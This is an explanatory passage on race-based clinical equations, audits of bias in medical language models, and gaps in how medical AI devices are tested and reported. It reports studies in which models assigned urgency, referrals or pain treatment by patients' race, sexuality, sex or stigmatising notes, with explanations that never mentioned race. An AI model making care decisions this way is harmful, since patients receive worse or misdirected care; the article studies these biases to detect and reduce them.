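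The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral lung function equations in 2023. The following year, Diao and colleagues estimated that the change could reclassify lung impairment in 12.5 million Americans. It could also raise yearly disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion and lower those to White veterans by $0.5 billion. The old and new equations were about equally good at predicting symptoms and deaths, so the choice between them could not be made on accuracy alone.

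In March 2026, new US heart disease guidelines replaced a race-based risk equation from 2013 with the race-free PREVENT equations, according to Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*. PREVENT estimates a person's risk over 10 and 30 years. It considers kidney health and can use a zip code, which is a proxy for race.

In her Undark article, Dr. LaShyra Nolen argues that removing race made the science more accurate. But PREVENT also draws on data from 6 million people, while its predecessor relied on studies that enrolled patients between 1968 and 1990. A fair test would compare two equations built from the same data, with the same inputs except race.

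The trend extends beyond these three organs. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more specialties and institutions have stopped using tools that take race into account.

### The case for and against race as an input

Opponents of race-based equations point out that race is a social category. Gichoya and colleagues note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. A yes-or-no question about race has no correct answer for a person with one Black and one White parent, and Nolen describes having to guess or ask before she could calculate a patient's risk. Presenting race as a biological cause may also discourage doctors from looking for the real cause, such as poor housing or a lack of treatment. The kidney coefficient shows that a race adjustment can delay care for years before the profession abandons it.

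Supporters of including race reply that groups can differ in risk for social reasons, and that a model without race will then misestimate their risk. If the true risk is 12% in a small group and 8% in a large one, and the other inputs don't distinguish the groups, a race-free model will predict something close to 8% for everyone. It will recommend treatment to too few people in the small group, whatever the cause of their higher risk.

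A model can also use race to correct for less complete records. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson argued this in 2024, using family history of colorectal cancer as their example. If a patient's relatives rarely saw a doctor, "no family history" may mean only that nobody diagnosed their cancer. A model that knows the patient's race can learn to give that entry less weight for groups whose family records are less complete.

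Both sides can be right about different tools. The race coefficient in kidney function equations changed how doctors interpreted a measurement, and measuring cystatin C is a more direct alternative. But no single blood test can replace everything race may stand for in a ten-year prediction of heart disease.

### How much race improves decisions

Better predictions matter only if they lead to better decisions. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, measured this effect on decisions for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They started from established risk models that include race and made race-free versions by calculating each person's risk as if the person belonged to each racial group in turn, then taking a weighted average.

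The race-free versions were clearly miscalibrated. They underestimated Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer. To find out what these errors cost, the researchers set the benefit of treating or screening someone who has the disease, or will develop it, at 1. Treating or screening anyone costs *c*. For a person with risk *r*, the expected gain is

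*r*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *r*)*c* = *r* − *c*

Treatment is worthwhile when a person's risk, *r*, is greater than *c*, so *c* is the threshold for treatment. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the threshold was a 7.5% risk of heart disease. If a person's true risk is 8% and a model that doesn't use race predicts 7%, the person misses a treatment with an expected gain of only 0.005.

| Disease | Threshold | Same decision with or without race | Net benefit of race-free model, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from race |
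|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

For heart disease, adding race as an input was worth as much as correctly treating two more people in every 10,000, with no downside. The gain was small because 98% of people would get the same advice with or without race, and the other 2% were close to the treatment threshold, where treating and not treating are almost equally good. Dividing the gain by the number of changed decisions shows that the true risks of this 2% were about 1 percentage point from the threshold on average. No racial group gained more than the equivalent of 17 per 10,000 for any of the diseases.

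Across 100 million adults, even a small average gain of 2 per 10,000 is equivalent to 20,000 people correctly treated. The gain is much larger when treatment is scarce. If only people with a heart disease risk above 12% could get statins, a person with a true risk of 13% and a predicted risk of 11% would lose an expected benefit of 0.055, eleven times as much as in the earlier example. For Black people, including race would then add about 80 per 10,000 to a baseline of 533. The case for considering race is therefore stronger when a hospital fills a limited number of places than when a doctor and patient discuss an easily available drug.

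The analysis favours models that include race because it assumes they are accurate. The averaging method may also make race-free models look worse than they are, because developers who build one from scratch can add other inputs that explain part of the difference between groups.

Coots and colleagues acknowledge that including race could make bias worse if the assumption of accurate labels is wrong. If doctors miss more cases in one group, for example, a model that includes race will learn that the group is healthier than it is.

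## Bias in medical language models

A kidney equation has a fixed list of inputs, so its developers can decide whether to include race. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, accepts whatever a doctor or patient types, and that text may state or hint at a patient's race, sex or poverty. Hospitals use these models to draft and summarise notes, and emergency departments are starting to test whether the models can help decide which patient to see first.

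### How bias gets in

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, which includes outdated medical claims. In 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about race-based medical myths, five times each. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports that every model repeated some of the myths. Models that write out their reasoning can rely on similar associations. Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine* describes how DeepSeek-R1 chose the race and sex of invented patients by linking diseases to groups, without citing figures on how common the diseases were.

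Developers then ask people to compare pairs of answers, and they train the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. A common method gives each answer a score *r* so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Suppose 80% of raters live in cities and prefer answer A, "go to a clinic today". The other 20% live far from any clinic and prefer answer B, which starts with a phone call. A will then score higher than B by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The model learns to give A to everyone, unless the question reveals where the patient lives.

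The company or hospital that offers the model also adds instructions. An instruction to consider how common each disease is in the patient's age group may improve diagnoses on average but make the model more likely to dismiss an unusual case.

Finally, a model's response can depend on how an illness is described. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, in *The Medium is the Message*, studied how clinically irrelevant features of a patient's message, such as typing errors, influence a model's treatment advice. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 pairs of details that hint at a patient's background without naming a group, and found that these details could change the urgency a model assigned to a case.

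### Changing one detail of a case

The standard test for bias copies a case, changes one detail and compares the answers. For *n* cases, the average effect of changing "White" to "Black" is

(1/*n*) × Σ [urgency(*x*ᵢ, Black) − urgency(*x*ᵢ, White)]

where *x*ᵢ is everything else in case *i*. Differences in illness or age between real Black and White patients cannot affect the result, because both versions describe the same person.

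Omar and colleagues ran one of the largest such tests in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. High-income patients were more likely to be offered advanced scans. The researchers next planned to simulate longer clinical conversations and to pilot models in hospitals, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*

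Age and sex can change which diseases are likely, so a difference between a model's answers to two versions of a case is not always a mistake. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same symptoms: a persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances. Each model answered 30 times for each combination of age and sex.

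| Model | Young women sent to emergency care | Young men sent to emergency care |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7% | 67% |

The gap disappeared at age 65. For young women, the models tended to diagnose idiopathic intracranial hypertension, raised pressure around the brain with no tumour or other visible cause. This was a reasonable guess because the condition mainly affects women of childbearing age. For men, the models still listed a tumour as a possible cause.

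But the most likely diagnosis is a poor guide to urgency. Suppose 140 young women and 100 young men have these symptoms, and 10 people in each group have a tumour. Fifty of the women and 10 of the men have the pressure condition. A tumour is then the cause in 7% of the women and 10% of the men, far too small a difference to justify sending nearly all the men to hospital and hardly any of the women. The pressure condition can also damage sight, so the women need a prompt examination even if the model's diagnosis is right. The 30 repetitions show that the models' answers were stable, but Wong tested only one set of symptoms, so the same gap may not exist for other illnesses.

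Language models also change their answers when nothing in the case changes. Young and Matthews cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which one model decided differently in 8.7% of repeated pairs, and in 17.9% when the decision was about controlled drugs. If a model changes 9% of its decisions when the question is repeated and 10% when the patient's race changes, race may have had almost no effect. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so a consistent shift in one direction is better evidence of bias than the total number of changes.

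Young and Matthews designed their own audit with this problem in mind. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on cases of pain, which doctors have long undertreated in Black and Hispanic patients. They either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them with a name. None of 1,386 comparisons between patients remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Differences in pain ratings between patient identities were all within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. On the 50 cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 comparisons were within a quarter of a point. The results for opioids were less certain because the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. For the same White man, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to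 93% across models.

Six of the cases in that audit were language model drafts that no clinician had reviewed. Invented cases are easy to control, but they tend to be tidier than real notes. Swapping a label in a real case leaves the rest of the record unchanged, so a test that changes only the word "Black" will miss bias in the wording, such as when a nurse writes about Black patients with more suspicion.

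### Teams of models

Developers have begun to combine copies of a model into teams that discuss a case before deciding, hoping the copies will correct each other's mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion also removes bias. They took 120 emergency cases from MIMIC, a database of patients at one Boston hospital, and made versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. Each team had five copies of one model, which answered separately, debated for two rounds and passed their answers to a final step that chose one decision. Triage followed the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

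The researchers tested five models in four team structures, running each of the 20 combinations three times. In one structure, every copy of the model received all the others' answers. In the other three, the copies were connected in a ring, a chain, or a hub with four spokes. The final decisions were more urgent on average for Black patients than for White patients in 57 of the 60 runs, and equally urgent in the other three.

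The table shows how the models answered before any discussion, in 1,440 comparisons each, and the largest gap among the teams' final decisions.

| Model | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Largest team gap, in triage levels | Structure with that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 80 | 25 | 0.064 | Chain |
| Mistral | 127 | 26 | 0.069 | Everyone sees everyone |
| MedGemma | 93 | 24 | 0.058 | Ring |
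| Phi-4 | 63 | 26 | 0.042 | Hub |
| Llama | 99 | 11 | 0.061 | Chain |

About 8% of the comparisons showed any change, which is within the range that repeating a question can produce. But 80% of the changes made the Black version more urgent, which random variation would not do. The copies all leaned the same way, so they had no disagreement to resolve through discussion.

A gap of 0.069 levels is equivalent to moving about 7 in every 100 patients up by one level. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) reports that the models' ordinary mistakes were much larger, averaging 0.71 to 1.04 levels. The 57 runs compare cases labelled Black with cases labelled White, although the article describes the experiment as adding "Black" to a case that mentions no race. The 60 runs reused the same 120 patients, so their results are not independent.

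Wang and colleagues call the effect "laundering" because the usual checks would not reveal it. Each model matched the urgency levels assigned by hospital staff about equally well for both versions, with average errors that differed by no more than 0.034 levels. But some of the gaps that the paper treats as a disparity are not much larger than 0.034, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. The models would also have failed a swap test before being combined into a team. A stronger argument for testing the whole system is that the written explanations did not reveal the disparity. In a further experiment, the researchers examined 1,983 explanations from cases where the two versions received different final decisions, and none mentioned race.

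The models showed no sex bias when tested alone. In teams with a hub, they tended to favor ordering more scans for men during the debate, but this tendency was gone before the final decision. A hospital that used only the final decision would have seen no effect on patients, but one that showed doctors the debate might have.

### Stigmatising details in the record

Swap tests show whether a detail changes a decision, but not whether the new decision is worse. A study by Jarrett and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* used real patients' later outcomes to test this. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how the researchers paired emergency patients at Stanford and at the Boston hospital who had looked equally ill on arrival, but only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source models had to choose which patient should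 have priority. With neutral clinical information, all three picked the right patient well above chance.

The researchers then added a detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that they ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department moved the model's choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

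Stigmatising wording did more damage than neutral wording, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, but the paired phrases did not always mean the same thing. One pair compared a patient receiving maintenance treatment for opioid use disorder with a patient who had injected heroin that day, a medical difference that would matter to a doctor. The study also used the outcomes of patients who may never have had the history that the researchers added. The experiment therefore shows that such details can distract a model from other signs of danger, but not how much of the effect comes from tone.

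In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put stigmatising sentences into clinical notes, tested nine models and found a similar problem. Doctors, who write the notes, are also susceptible to such language.

A model that gives patients lower priority because of stigmatising details in their records could be racially biased even if it ignores race. In *Negative Patient Descriptors* (2022), Sun, Oliwa and colleagues found that the odds of having a negative description, such as "not compliant", in their records were about 2.5 times as high for Black patients as for White patients at a Chicago medical centre. Suppose a stigmatising detail appears in the records of 10% of high-risk Black patients and 4% of high-risk White patients, and the model moves 9% of those patients down the queue because of it. The model will then wrongly delay 9 in every 1,000 high-risk Black patients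 and fewer than 4 in every 1,000 high-risk White patients, even though changing the race label in a patient's record would not change the model's decision.

### Why the direction of bias varies

Older studies mostly found that language models gave minority patients less care. For example, Young and Matthews cite tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. But in the tests by Omar and by Wang, models assigned more urgent care to Black patients, and the few significant differences within individual models in the pain audit also favoured Black patients.

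One possible explanation is that developers have trained newer models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, and some overcorrect. If so, a name that suggests race should produce a different result from an explicit label, because the name is less likely to trigger that caution. Young and Matthews tested this for decisions about pain and found no significant disadvantage for patients with Black or Hispanic names. They used only two names per group and studied only decisions about pain, so the explanation may still hold elsewhere.

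Bias also depends on the type of decision. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) asked models which of two patients should get the next appointment. In gynaecology, GPT-4o and Grok 3 put women who were not transgender ahead of transgender men. In mental health, they put transgender patients first, on the assumption that being transgender made them vulnerable. Both choices came from stereotypes, even though the second favoured transgender patients. Adding symptoms to the cases reduced the bias, which suggests that tests with vague cases overstate the bias that would occur with a full medical record.

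The two triage studies of 2026 appear to conflict, perhaps partly because Wang and colleagues looked for any shift in urgency, while Jarrett and colleagues looked for harmful ones. If the word "Black" makes a model treat a case as more urgent, adding it to the record of a patient who is about to deteriorate would help that patient and so would not count as harm. A shift of a few hundredths of a triage level would also rarely change a choice between two patients.

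### When more urgent care is a correction

Wang and colleagues consider the extra urgency for Black patients a harm because it depends on race rather than medical need. Unnecessary tests and admissions carry risks, and in a crowded waiting room, moving one patient up makes another wait longer.

The opposite view is that the model may be correcting for existing disparities in triage. Observational studies have found that Black and Hispanic patients receive less urgent triage scores than White patients with the same complaints, according to *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026). It is uncertain how much of this difference comes from staff bias, because unequal access to healthcare may also affect how ill patients are when they arrive.

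For the shift to be a correction, the same record would have to mean something different for the two groups:

P(needs urgent care | record, Black) > P(needs urgent care | record, White)

In the earlier pulse oximeter example, a reading of 94% hid dangerously low oxygen in 12% of Black patients and 4% of White patients. A model could therefore be right to treat a Black patient with this reading as more urgent, but the same reason would not apply to a patient with a broken ankle and no borderline oxygen reading. Researchers could check by comparing how often Black and White patients with similar records deteriorate, and whether the model adds urgency in the cases where the two groups differ.

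The evidence from *Disparity Laundering* does not support a targeted correction. In the 60 cases with a score from hospital staff, four of the five models were slightly more accurate for the Black version, but this was because the models tended to rate patients as less urgent than staff did. Any shift towards greater urgency would have improved accuracy, so White patients should have received it as well. The staff's scores are also an imperfect standard if staff themselves underrate some patients.

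Mental health referrals are harder to defend as a benefit. If a patient with chest pain is sent for a psychiatric assessment because he is gay, the referral counts as more care, but the assessment may delay care for his chest pain.

### Patients invented by AI

Medical schools have started using language models to play patients in practice interviews. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an audit of 4,320 simulated conversations about PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. The researchers tested 216 combinations of six characteristics, running each combination 20 times. The simulated patients mentioned anal sex in 100% of the cases about gay men, 83% about bisexual men and 3% about heterosexual men. The six characteristics together explained 32% of the variation in the patients' overall sexual risk.

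Sexual behaviour differs between gay and heterosexual men, so some difference in risk is realistic. But a student who sees only high-risk gay men and low-risk heterosexual men can get every answer right by asking about orientation without asking about behaviour. The student would then miss a heterosexual patient who needs PrEP.

The audit also found two errors that cancelled each other out. The model wrote case descriptions in which women drank more alcohol, but when it played the patients, it portrayed women as drinking less. A school that checked only the complete conversation would have missed both errors. If it then replaced the AI's case descriptions with its own, the second error would no longer be offset. The study covered one medical scenario, so other simulated patients may be more or less stereotyped.

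### Languages other than English

A model learns less about medicine in a language with little medical text. Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2024), in *Better to Ask in English*, found that GPT-3.5's answers to health questions were less accurate and less consistent in Spanish, Chinese and Hindi than in English. Newer models are much better at all four languages, so the size of the gap they measured is out of date, but models have far less text to learn from in smaller languages.

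*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, a more recent study, reports that six models chose the right level of care in 89% of cases. The researchers also rated how readable the answers were in Chinese. Half of the 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, so a model that always recommended it would have scored 50%. The 89% figure doesn't show whether the models perform differently across languages. Measuring that would require testing the same model on the same cases in two languages, with a native speaker checking that the translation hasn't made the cases harder.

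Translating each question into English first may help, but it adds another source of error. Kulkarni and Visweswaran warn that AI translation tools have made significant errors in clinical settings. Suppose a translator distorts 5% of messages so seriously that the model answers all of them wrongly, and the model also answers 10% of the others wrongly. The total error rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%, compared with 10% for people who write in English.

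The groups at risk also differ between countries. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models (Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan) for bias by sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave ethnic minorities out of the teaching cases it wrote. Qwen recommended more transfers for uninsured patients and less pain medication for women. A test that uses only American racial categories would miss the omission of China's ethnic minorities.

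### Benchmarks and the people who rate them

In 2024, Pfohl and colleagues at Google published EquityMedQA, seven sets of medical questions designed to provoke biased answers. Researchers and health equity experts wrote some of the questions, and a language model generated others. One set covers tropical and infectious diseases, and two contain pairs of questions that differ in a detail about the patient. Doctors, health equity experts and members of the public gave more than 17,000 ratings, mostly to answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model at the time. The raters looked for problems such as stereotypes, missing information for some groups, and a failure to challenge a false assumption in the question.

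Health equity experts generally reported bias more often than doctors did. A benchmark's result can therefore depend on how it combines their ratings. If an equity expert flags 30% of answers and two doctors each flag 5%, independently of one another, at least one of the three will flag 37% of answers, but a majority will flag only 3%. A developer who publishes the majority verdict will report very little bias, because that count excludes the answers that only the expert flagged.

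OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is broader. It contains 5,000 conversations in 49 languages. The criteria for a good answer were written by 262 doctors who between them had practised in 60 countries. Because there are more than 48,000 criteria, a language model marks the answers. When the benchmark appeared, GPT-4o scored 32% and OpenAI's newer o3 scored 60%. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, o3 scored 32%, and GPT-5 reached 46% a few months later.

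These scores measure the quality of advice but provide little information about bias. The conversations in one language are not translations of those in another, so a lower score in Swahili might mean only that the Swahili questions were harder. A model could also improve its total score while giving women worse advice than men. Young and Matthews describe FairMedQA, which measures such gaps directly. It has 4,806 pairs of exam-style questions that differ in the patient's characteristics, and the accuracy of 12 models differed between groups by 3 to 19 percentage points. Exam questions have an agreed answer, so a fall in accuracy is easier to interpret than a change in urgency, but they also provide four options to choose from, which few real consultations do.

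### What has reduced bias

Telling a model to be fair has worked poorly. Wang and colleagues added a fairness instruction to the final step of each team's decision and, in a separate test, removed every mention of race from that step. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.02 levels or reduced it consistently, because the copies' earlier triage scores and test orders already reflected the bias. Asking each copy to recognise and correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations.

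The researchers had more success when they gave each of the five copies a different version of the patient: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or with no race stated. When every copy saw all the others' answers, the final gap between copies given the Black patient and copies given the White patient was 67% to 94% smaller than in the ordinary teams. In the chain, where each copy saw only the previous copy's answer, the method failed or widened the gap in most models.

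A much simpler remedy, withholding the patient's race from everyone on the team, did just as well in this experiment. The versions are then identical, so the gap is zero by definition, and accuracy stayed within 0.04 levels of the ordinary team's. Race is harder to remove from a real record, where a name, a language or a neighbourhood may reveal it. Removing it also prevents the model from allowing for a misleading oximeter reading.

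Stigmatising language may be easier to deal with, because a hospital can look for it before a model uses the notes. George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased?* (2026) describes a study in which language models showed promise at detecting it. Their performance depended heavily on how random their output was set to be, with larger models doing best at less random settings and smaller ones at more random settings. Automatic rewrites would still need checking, because a tool that changed "injected heroin today" to "history of substance use" would remove a fact an emergency doctor needs.

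Kulkarni and Visweswaran also describe EquityGuard, a method that compares a model's responses across clinical scenarios to detect and reduce unequal treatment before release. Whatever remedy a hospital chooses, Jarrett recommends testing each tool against real patients' outcomes, because bias varied so much between models. The pain audit is a reason to repeat the test after every change of settings, because different configurations produced very different opioid decisions for the same question about the same patient.

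## How medical AI is tested and what the tests miss

Before a medical AI system goes on sale, its developer usually tests it on stored scans or records whose correct answers are already known, and counts the mistakes. A system can pass this test even if it works poorly for one group of patients. This can happen when the developer averages the results across all patients, takes the test patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, or includes so few people from a small group that the system's errors on them could be due to chance.

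### How much an average can hide

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, calculated how badly a product could do in one group without lowering its published average. If *S* is the overall sensitivity and *x* is the group's share of the patients who have the disease, the lowest possible sensitivity in that group is

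1 − (1 − *S*) / *x*

A program's overall sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, can hide a much lower sensitivity in one group, because every patient it misses could belong to that group. Published sensitivities for Lunit Insight CXR, which reads chest X-rays, averaged 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients on average. If women were also 47% of those with disease, the program could have found every sick man and only 66% of the sick women. Sensitivity could be much lower in smaller groups. Asian patients typically made up 14% of a dataset. If they were also 14% of those with disease, a product with an overall sensitivity of 86% could in theory miss every Asian patient with disease.

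The calculation by Walston and colleagues shows that the average cannot rule out a product this bad, but they do not suggest that one exists. Separate results for each group could rule this out if the labels in the test data are correct.

### Testing where the system learned

If the patients set aside for testing come from the same hospital as the training data, they were scanned on the same machines and seen by the same doctors. The X-ray model in the earlier shortcut example would pass such a test because its predictions went wrong only at a second hospital.

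Even a widely used system can do poorly when outsiders test it. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent test of Epic's model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

A buyer often can't find out where a company tested its product. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices and found the number of test sites for only 127. The median for those 127 devices was four sites.

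Results can also vary with the equipment. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers products approved in Japan, describes a lung nodule detection system with a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners. False alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient, depending on the scanner's manufacturer. If hospitals in poorer areas tend to own the scanners on which a system does worse, it will be less accurate for their patients.

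### Ten cases in a subgroup

Suppose a developer tests a system on 2,000 patients, of whom 5% have the disease. If a subgroup makes up 10% of the patients and has the disease at the same rate, it has 200 members and about 10 cases. The system finds 8 of these 10 cases and 72 of the 90 cases among everyone else, so its measured sensitivity is 80% in both groups.

The Wilson formula gives a range of true values that fit such a result. For a measured share *q* among *n* cases, the 95% interval is

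[*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

If a system detects 72 of 90 cases of a disease, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 71% to 87%. If it detects 8 of 10 cases in a subgroup, the interval runs from 49% to 94%, so the system may detect nearly all of the subgroup's cases or miss half of them.

A test with only 10 cases from a subgroup can mislead in either direction. A system whose true sensitivity in the subgroup is 60% will find at least 8 of the 10 cases about one time in six, and so appear fair. A system whose true sensitivity is 80% will find 6 or fewer about one time in eight, and so appear biased.

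The same test measures false alarms much more precisely, because the subgroup has 190 healthy members. If the system wrongly flags 10 of them, the interval for the false positive rate is 3% to 9%. A developer can therefore have good evidence about false alarms in a small group and almost none about missed disease.

Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 62 cases, as calculated earlier for rare diseases. In this example, a random sample would need 12,400 patients to include 62 cases from the subgroup. A difference in sensitivity between two groups is harder to measure, because a margin of error of 10 points in each group gives a margin of about 14 points for the difference (√(10² + 10²)).

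Many published tests are too small even to compare men with women. Walston and colleagues looked at 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis detection products. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, a dataset needs about 139 tuberculosis cases of each sex. By this type of calculation, 14 of the 21 datasets were probably too small.

Combining several studies of one product would help, but only if each study reports how many patients were in each group. Of 67 studies that reported results by age, 27 did not give these numbers.

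### What companies disclose to the public

The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence behind the AI devices it authorises, and several teams have searched them for information about patients. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 AI devices from 2024 and compared them with an earlier review of 692 devices. Lin and colleagues covered nearly the same period as the earlier review and also counted how often a summary gave separate results for different groups. The table combines the three reviews.

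| Information in the summary | Devices from 1995–2023 | Devices from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity of patients | 3.6% | 15.5% |
| Sex of patients | – | 43.5% |
| Socioeconomic data | 0.9% | – |
| Separate results for any subgroup | 8.7% | – |
| Separate results by race or ethnicity | 2.5% | – |

Reporting of race and ethnicity has increased about fourfold, but most summaries still omit it. Listing who took part doesn't show how well the device worked for each group. Lin and colleagues found subgroup results for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared from 2021 to July 2023. The increase followed FDA recommendations on monitoring bias, although other pressures on companies may have contributed.

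The tests behind these summaries were often small. Among the summaries that gave the number of patients, the median was 300. Even if half of those patients had the disease, a subgroup making up 10% of the patients would have only about 15 cases.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 903 devices and found reports of clinical performance studies for about half. Fewer than a third of those studies gave results by sex, and about a quarter considered age groups. In the Japanese review, no product came with results by age, sex or ethnicity.

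A gap in a public summary does not prove that a company skipped the test, because the company may have given the FDA more detail in confidence. Only 29% of the 2024 summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom a system does not flag), partly because neither measure applies to software that only sharpens an image.

The usual route to market puts little pressure on companies to collect more evidence. In 2024, 95% of AI devices went through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If nobody tested the older product on different groups, comparing the new one with it does not show how well the new one works for each group. About a third of the older products that companies used for comparison in 2024 were not on the FDA's list of AI devices.

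### Trials and journal articles

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for stronger evidence on the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They followed links from FDA summaries to a public registry of clinical trials and searched for related papers. They found registered trials for 34 devices, of which 12 had posted results. Only three trials had a main outcome that directly affects patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured accuracy.

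Nine of the 34 trials reported results by subgroup. Five reported them by sex, four by age, three by race or ethnicity, and none by language. Nearly three-quarters of the 34 trials had fewer than 500 participants. Most trials excluded children, 42% of the heart trials excluded pregnant women, and several trials, particularly in neurology, excluded people who did not speak English. A hospital that buys one of these devices may well use it on patients from all of these excluded groups.

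The true number of trials is probably higher, since the search could miss any that an FDA summary did not link to. The paper's abstract also describes all 34 trials as prospective, meaning that they followed patients forward in time, but its table lists four as retrospective. These problems could change the count somewhat, but unless they are very large, trials are still uncommon among the 1,357 devices.

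Journal articles often omit how well a product works for different groups of patients. Walston and colleagues found 545 published tests of 252 commercial radiology products. Of these, 77 (14%) reported both patient numbers and results by sex, age or race, and only eight did so by race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report subgroup results. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were about as likely to report them as other studies, but the margin of error was wide, and their odds could have been half those of other studies or almost twice as high.

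### Why a system cannot pass every fairness check

A developer with plenty of patients from every group faces another problem, which is that some reasonable definitions of fairness contradict each other. Let *p* be the share of a group with the disease and PPV the positive predictive value. For every correct flag, the system raises (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. The number of correct flags is proportional to *p* × sensitivity, and the number of healthy people is proportional to 1 − *p*, so

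false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in 2017, in a paper on scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The next table applies it to two groups of 1,000 patients. The disease affects 10% of group A and 20% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 200 |
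| Correct flags | 80 | 160 |
| False alarms | 80 | 160 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 8.9% (80 of 900) | 20% (160 of 800) |

The system detects 80% of sick patients in both groups, and half of the patients it flags in each group are sick. Yet a healthy person in group B is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in group A. If the developer lowered group B's false positive rate to 8.9% while keeping sensitivity at 80%, the positive predictive value in group B would rise to 69%, compared with 50% in group A.

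A system that detects at least some cases of a disease can have equal results for both groups on all three measures only if the disease is equally common in both or the system produces no false positives. The mismatch is small when the disease is almost equally common in both groups. If 10% of one group and 11% of the other had the disease, for example, the false positive rates would be 8.9% and 9.9%.

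Calibration conflicts with equal error rates for a similar reason. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 10% or 60%, these risks are exactly right in both groups, and the system flags everyone with a risk of 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 10% risk | 800, of whom 80 are ill | 400, of whom 40 are ill |
| Patients with a 60% risk | 200, of whom 120 are ill | 600, of whom 360 are ill |
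| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

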